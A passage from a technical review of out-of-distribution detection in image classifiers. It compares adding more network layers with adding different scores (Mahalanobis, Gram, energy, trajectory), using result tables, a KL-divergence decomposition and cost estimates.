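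Near-OOD detection was again the weak point. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, Prototype Fusion reached 74.5% on ResNet-18 and 67.6% on DenseNet, below the softmax baseline on both networks. It did much better on house numbers, with 95.5% on ResNet-18 and 96.3% on DenseNet. Gul and colleagues report a DenseNet average of 88.9% over the two OOD datasets, but 67.6% and 96.3% average to 82.0%, below LaREx's 84.3%.

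Using the last three stages worked better than using only the final features on all three in-distribution datasets. Weighting the three stages equally also worked better than favouring any one of them. About 5% to 10% of the training images were enough to compute good prototypes.

### Why adding every layer can hurt

Layers whose scores don't change on OOD inputs weaken a sum, just as uninformative scores do. Suppose a network has 12 layers whose scores are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. OOD inputs raise the last layer's score by 2 and two other layers' scores by 1.5 each, and leave the other nine unchanged.

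| Layers in the sum | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer only | 92.1% |
| The three that react | 97.9% |
| All twelve, equal weights | 84.6% |
| All twelve, best weights | 98.0% |

The best weights are zero for the nine useless layers, but finding those weights requires OOD data, which Lee and colleagues use in their regression. Without such data, using only a few layers limits how much useless layers can worsen detection.

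Taking the maximum over layers has the same drawback as an "any" vote over scores. If only one layer's score shifts, by 3 standard deviations, detection at a 5% false-alarm rate falls from 91% using that layer alone to 82% using the maximum over three layers and 66% over twelve. This could explain LA-OOD's losses on LSUN, since a photograph of a room may not shift the scores at most layers.

Correlation limits the gain here too. If the scores at all 12 layers shift by 2 standard deviations but have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, averaging three of them raises the AUROC from 92.1% to 93.6%, and averaging all 12 raises it only to 94.1%.

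A layer whose scores vary widely can also outweigh the others. That may have contributed to the fall from 92% to 74% when Darrin and colleagues averaged Mahalanobis distances over all layers of their text classifiers. The isolation forest reached 94% with the same distances, so the layer scores still contained the information that the plain mean discarded.

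## Does another score add more than another layer?

Most studies add either layers or different scores to a detector, but not both. Two studies allow a direct comparison, although neither was designed to make one.

### Adding the layers first and the scores second

Magesh and colleagues applied their p-value procedure to several sets of scores, which shows how much each addition contributes. The table gives the percentage of OOD images detected at a 10% false-alarm rate, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. "All layers" means five layers of a ResNet-34 and four of a DenseNet.

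| Scores | ResNet-34, house numbers | ResNet-34, ImageNet | DenseNet, house numbers | DenseNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 82.8 | 85.5 | 93.0 | 82.8 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 87.9 | 96.9 | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| Gram, all layers | 95.6 | 92.6 | 89.9 | 80.1 |
| Energy | 73.2 | 76.8 | 42.4 | 94.9 |
| Mahalanobis layers and energy | 91.9 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 98.1 |
| Gram layers and energy | 96.8 | 94.5 | 90.8 | 95.2 |
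| Mahalanobis layers and Gram layers | 96.2 | 96.4 | 94.2 | 92.8 |
| All of them | 97.1 | 97.0 | 94.6 | 97.2 |

The first two columns show opposite results. On house numbers, the extra layers cut the share of missed images from 17% to 12%, and the other scores cut it to 3%. On ImageNet pictures, the extra layers account for nearly all of the improvement, and the other scores add 0.1 points.

Some of the gains look smaller when the combinations are compared with single scores. On house numbers with the ResNet-34, the usual sum of Gram deviations over layers detects 96.0% alone, so the full combination adds only about one point. On ImageNet pictures with the DenseNet, adding energy to the Gram layers raises detection from 80.1% to 95.2%, but energy alone reaches 94.9%. The real advantage of combining them is that the result stays close to the better of the two. On house numbers, where energy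 detects only 42%, the same pair still detects 91%.

An extra score can also make detection worse. Adding the Gram layers to the Mahalanobis layers lowers detection of ImageNet pictures on the DenseNet from 95.2% to 92.8%. The Gram scores are weak there and use up part of the allowed false alarms.

The next table shows the detection rates for each ID dataset, averaged over two networks and four OOD datasets. For CIFAR-100, the only other score is Gram, because Magesh and colleagues expected energy to be unreliable with 100 classes.

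| ID data | Mahalanobis, one layer | Mahalanobis, all layers | With the other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| House numbers | 95.2 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.4 | 85.3 | 87.0 |

On these averages, layers add far more than scores. There are three reasons not to take that at face value.

The Mahalanobis layers are always added first, and no row combines energy or Gram with just one of them. With CIFAR-10, the other scores can therefore help only with the 5% of images that the layers still miss.

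The starting layer can also be unusually poor. With CIFAR-100 and the ResNet-34, the Mahalanobis score from the starting layer alone detects only 35% of ImageNet pictures, and using all layers raises this to 86%. Some of that gain comes from no longer relying on one poor layer.

Three of the four OOD sets for CIFAR-10 consist of large photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The shrinking probably left jagged artefacts, which make such pictures easy for early layers to detect. On those three sets, the layers add 10.4 points on average, while the other scores add 0.8. On house numbers, which need no shrinking, the layers add 2.7 points and the other scores add 5.3. The artefacts can't explain all of the layers' advantage, though. With house numbers as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the layers add 2.2 and 3.4 points on the two networks, while the other scores take away 1.0 and 2.4.

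The merging rule matters about as much as the extra scores. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, replacing the procedure with a Bonferroni rule over the same scores worsens results by 1.4 points on average, while adding Gram and energy improves them by 1.9 points. These results are also older and small-scale. They come from a 2022 paper, revised in 2023, that tested two convolutional networks on small images.

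### Where must the missing information lie?

*Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, July 2026) uses an identity to show what other layers could contain that the last one does not. Let E be the features at the last layer and R the features at all earlier layers, and let P and Q be the distributions of these features for ID and OOD inputs, respectively.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(P‖Q) measures how different two distributions are. It is the average, over ID inputs, of log(p/q), where p and q are the two densities, and it is zero only if the distributions are the same. The chain rule splits it into two terms:

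D(P_{R,E} ‖ Q_{R,E}) = D(P_E ‖ Q_E) + E_{e∼P_E} [D(P_{R|E=e} ‖ Q_{R|E=e})]

It follows from writing the density ratio as the ratio for E times the ratio for R given E, taking logarithms and averaging over ID inputs. This is the factorisation used earlier to show when a second score helps.

The first term is the difference visible at the last layer. Scores computed from E, such as energy and nearest-neighbour distance, can use only this term, however many a detector combines. The second term compares the earlier layers of inputs that have the same final features, so it contains any difference that the last layer has lost.

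As an extreme example, suppose an earlier layer has four possible states, a, b, c and d, and the last layer merges a with b and c with d.

| Earlier state | Last state | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 45% | 5% |
| b | 1 | 5% | 45% |
| c | 2 | 45% | 5% |
| d | 2 | 5% | 45% |

Half of the ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs end in each final state, so the first term is zero and every last-layer score performs at chance. The second term is 0.8 log 9, or about 1.76. A detector that flags b and d catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 10% of ID inputs.

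The identity does not prove that earlier layers are useful, as De la Jara and colleagues stress. It holds for any pair of distributions for which the divergences exist, even if the second term is zero. The term is zero, for example, when every layer's computation can be reversed, because the final features then determine all the earlier ones. Even if the term is large, a detector fitted to a limited number of ID images may not be able to use it. In the example, flagging b and d works only because the states that are rare among ID inputs are more common among OOD inputs.

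Recording many layers does not create information either. Each layer is a fixed function of the one before, so the first recorded layer already contains all the information in the later ones. (This is exact for complete activations, but only approximate for detectors that average each layer into one vector.) Later layers help because they put the information into a form that a simple score can use.

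### A score for surprising transitions

Stacked scores ask whether an image looks normal at each layer. The trajectory score of De la Jara and colleagues instead measures whether the step from one layer to the next is normal, given where the image was before. It works as follows:

1. For every class c and layer l, compute the mean feature vector μ_{l,c} of the training images. The sequence of means is the class's usual route through the network.
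2. Assign a new image to the class with the nearest mean at the last layer, and subtract that class's route at every layer: r_l = z_l − μ_{l,c}.
3. Let a small network, trained on ID images, predict r_{l+1} from r_l.
4. Divide each squared prediction error by its average on ID images, and add up the results over all features and layers.

In symbols, with r̂ for the prediction, i for a feature and σ² for the average squared error, the score is

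D(x) = Σ_l Σ_i (r_{l+1,i} − r̂_{l+1,i})² / σ²_{l,i}

If the prediction for one feature is 0.5 and the true value is 0.9, the squared error is 0.16. That adds 4 to the score if the feature's average squared error on ID images is 0.04, but only 0.4 if the average is 0.4. The same error therefore counts more for features that are easier to predict on ID images.

The score depends on such predictability, and a control confirms that it exists. On eight networks and two datasets, a linear predictor explained between 30% and 77% of the variance in an image's next step. When the researchers paired each step with the previous state of a different image, the predictor explained none of the variance. However, they found no sign that the forward direction is special, since predicting a layer from the next one was easier than the reverse.

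This adds a new score to the grid, with values computed between layers. It uses many layers, but it isn't the same as computing an existing score at each of them.

### The fusion is a weighted sum

De la Jara and colleagues add the trajectory score to an existing last-layer score S₀. They standardize both on ID data, predict D from S₀ with a straight line aS₀ + b, and add only the part that the line does not explain:

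S = S₀ + 0.3 (D − aS₀ − b)

The term in brackets is uncorrelated with S₀ on ID images, and in that sense it is new evidence, but the two can still rise together on OOD images.

Collecting the terms gives S = (1 − 0.3a)S₀ + 0.3D, apart from a constant. Since both scores are standardized, a is roughly their correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the weights are 0.85 and 0.3. The ratio of D's weight to S₀'s ranges from 0.30 when the scores are uncorrelated to 0.43 when they are perfectly correlated. The fusion is therefore an ordinary weighted sum with a fairly small weight on the new score, and the regression changes that relative weight only a little.

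### Results on 38 networks

The tests cover 38 networks and five in-distribution (ID) datasets from OpenOOD v1.5. The last-layer distances make almost no mistakes on handwritten digits, which leaves 152 combinations of network and dataset where improvement is possible.

The main base score is Mahalanobis++, the Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length 1. Adding the trajectory score lowered its FPR95 in 131 of the 152 cases, by 4.3 points on average. The table gives average FPR95 for four base scores. X-Mahalanobis is a version of the distance that pools several layers.

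| Base score | Near-OOD, alone | Near-OOD, with trajectory | Far-OOD, alone | Far-OOD, with trajectory | Cases improved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9 | 40.8 | 24.8 | 19.2 | 131 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.6 | 38.0 | 24.1 | 13.7 | 142 |
| X-Mahalanobis | 46.2 | 45.5 | 22.4 | 18.6 | 106 |
| K-nearest-neighbour | 51.9 | 46.6 | 29.2 | 18.5 | 127 |

In the columns for the scores alone, X-Mahalanobis, which pools layers, is 2.4 points better than Mahalanobis++ on far-OOD data and 3.3 points worse on near-OOD data. This fits the earlier finding that using several layers mostly helps with inputs that have unusual colours and textures.

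The trajectory score also helps most with far-OOD detection. De la Jara and colleagues suggest that a near-OOD image often looks like a member of some known class and follows that class's trajectory. Adding the trajectory score to X-Mahalanobis, which already covers several layers, improved near-OOD detection in only 74 of the 152 cases.

All 21 failures with Mahalanobis++ were on the two ImageNet datasets. The Swin transformers, which process an image in four stages of decreasing resolution, had some of the worst results. For Swin-B on ImageNet-1K, FPR95 rose from 28.2% to 33.5%. One of the best results was for DINOv2 on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 12.5%.

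### Four candidates for the same place

Any second signal might help, whatever it measures. To check this, De la Jara and colleagues kept Mahalanobis++, the fusion formula and the weight of 0.3, and changed only the added score. They used 12 networks and two ID datasets, giving 24 cases. The figures are average reductions in FPR95, in percentage points.

| Added score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | Both | Cases improved |
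|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 4.75 | 2.05 | 3.40 | 22 of 24 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 3.71 | 2.54 | 3.12 | 22 of 24 |
| X-Mahalanobis | 2.10 | 0.82 | 1.46 | 21 of 24 |
| Random noise | −0.51 | −1.07 | −0.79 | 0 of 24 |

Noise made detection worse in every case, so the formula alone does not produce the gains.

The two middle rows come closest to a fair comparison of another score with another layer. Relative Mahalanobis changes the score function but stays at the last layer, while X-Mahalanobis keeps the same kind of distance and adds more layers. With the same base, weight and networks, the different score helped about twice as much as the extra layers.

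That result has limits. X-Mahalanobis partly repeats the base score, because both measure distances to class means, and it might work better with a weight other than 0.3. Relative Mahalanobis is also closely related to the base score, and the test included no logit score such as energy, which earlier evidence suggests would differ more. The trajectory score also uses many layers, and it had the largest average gain. So the weak showing of X-Mahalanobis is stronger evidence about pooling distances than about the value of earlier layers. On ImageNet-200, though, relative Mahalanobis, which uses only the last layer, did better than the trajectory score.

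### Do the gains add up?

The sequential test adds both relative Mahalanobis and the trajectory score to Mahalanobis++, in either order. These are again reductions in FPR95, averaged over the 24 cases:

| Order | First addition | Second addition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis, then trajectory | 3.12 | 2.71 | 5.84 |
| Trajectory, then relative Mahalanobis | 3.40 | 2.45 | 5.84 |

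The total gain is 90% of the 6.52 points (3.12 + 3.40) that the two improvements would give if they were fully independent. They overlap more on CIFAR-10, where the total is 7.03 points instead of 8.46. On ImageNet-200, the total of about 4.65 points is slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, 4.59.

This is better evidence than the ablation by Magesh and colleagues because it also tests the reverse order. Whichever score was added second helped in at least 21 of the 24 cases. It can therefore be worth using both a different score at the last layer and a score that reads earlier layers. The test did not include X-Mahalanobis, so it does not cover a plain layer stack.

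### Recent tests that compare only layers

Two other studies from 2026 vary the layers without adding different score functions. *MM++* (Hossain, Islam Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) scales the features of two layers to length 1, joins them into one vector, and computes a single Mahalanobis distance on it. The joint covariance matrix captures how the layers normally vary together, so the detector can also flag unusual combinations of features from the two layers. The method always includes the last feature layer. It uses ID data to choose the other, picking the layer where the variance of the features most abruptly becomes concentrated in fewer directions.

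With a ViT-B/16 and ImageNet-1K as ID data, the average AUROC was 89.8% for Mahalanobis++ and 92.2% for its two-layer version. Replacing Mahalanobis++ with its relative version changed the average by just 0.03 points. Only the second layer helped here, but the test provides little evidence about combining the two scores, because one replaced the other.

Another experiment shows how easily other changes can pass for the effect of a layer. It used corrupted pictures as OOD data and a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes as ID data:

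| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++, last layer | 74.9 |
| Two layers, usual covariance estimate | 76.1 |
| Two layers, regularised covariance estimate | 84.4 |

The regularised estimate pulls the covariance matrix towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes its inverse more stable. Going from the first row to the second adds 1.2 points, and using the regularised estimate adds another 8.3. The comparison has no row for one layer with the regularised estimate, so it can't separate the two effects completely. Hossain and colleagues also varied the number of layers. AUROC rose sharply from one layer to two, dropped at three and then rose again.

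*Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found a similar dependence on the network. It tested two medical models trained on images and text. As layers were added one by one, AUROC kept improving for UniMedCLIP but eventually fell for BioMedCLIP.

### What each option requires

With results this mixed, practical needs may settle the choice. The table compares four kinds of detector.

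| Detector | Access to the network | ID data for the scores | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several logit scores | Logits | None | Which scores |
| Logit and last-layer feature scores | Logits and last features | Class means and covariance, or stored features | Which scores, and their weights |
| One distance score at several layers | Features at every layer used | Class means and covariance for each layer | Which layers, and their weights |
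| Trajectory and last-layer scores | Features at every layer used | Labelled images to train the predictor | Predictor, and weight |

All four also need ID data to set the threshold, and more if the merging rule has to be fitted.

A user who receives only logits can combine different scores but can't combine one score across layers. Some logit scores are nearly identical, which may limit the gain. However, in tests by Yang and colleagues, logit scores were the most consistent group across kinds of network, while feature scores differed most between convolutional networks and transformers.

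One forward pass produces the logits and the features of every layer, so adding a score or a layer usually requires no further pass through the network. The exceptions are scores that need gradients. GradNorm requires a backward pass, and ODIN and the pre-processing of the original Mahalanobis stack require a backward pass followed by another forward pass on the altered image. Adding one of these scores can easily take more computation than adding ten layers.

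De la Jara and colleagues tested their trajectory score on six networks with one graphics card. It added 0.29 to 0.36 milliseconds per image, or 6% to 23% of the running time, and 36 to 82 megabytes of memory.

For a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K, a Mahalanobis score requires storing 1,000 class means of 768 numbers each and a 768 × 768 covariance matrix, or about 1.4 million numbers per layer. All 12 layers need about 16 million. A neighbour search over the full training set stores 1.28 million feature vectors per layer, which is nearly a billion numbers. Joining layers into one vector takes more storage than scoring them separately, because the covariance matrix grows with the square of the vector's length. For all 12 layers, the matrix would have 85 million entries.

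For ImageNet-1K, the trajectory score used 50 labelled images per class for fitting and 30 for calibration, or 80,000 in total. For CIFAR-10, it usually used 1,000 and 300 per class, or 13,000 in total.

There are many possible sets of scores or layers to combine. Rules that need only in-distribution (ID) data, such as low entropy, can guide the choice of layers. For scores, Reehorst and Schniter list the lack of a clear way to choose as a limitation of their method.

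The trajectory score avoids the search by using every recorded layer and a fixed weight of 0.3. In a later check on 17 combinations of network and dataset, every weight from 0.1 to 1 gave an average gain. The gain levelled off near a weight of 0.5, but the largest loss on any single OOD dataset kept growing as the weight increased. A user without OOD data therefore has reason to keep the weight of an added score small.
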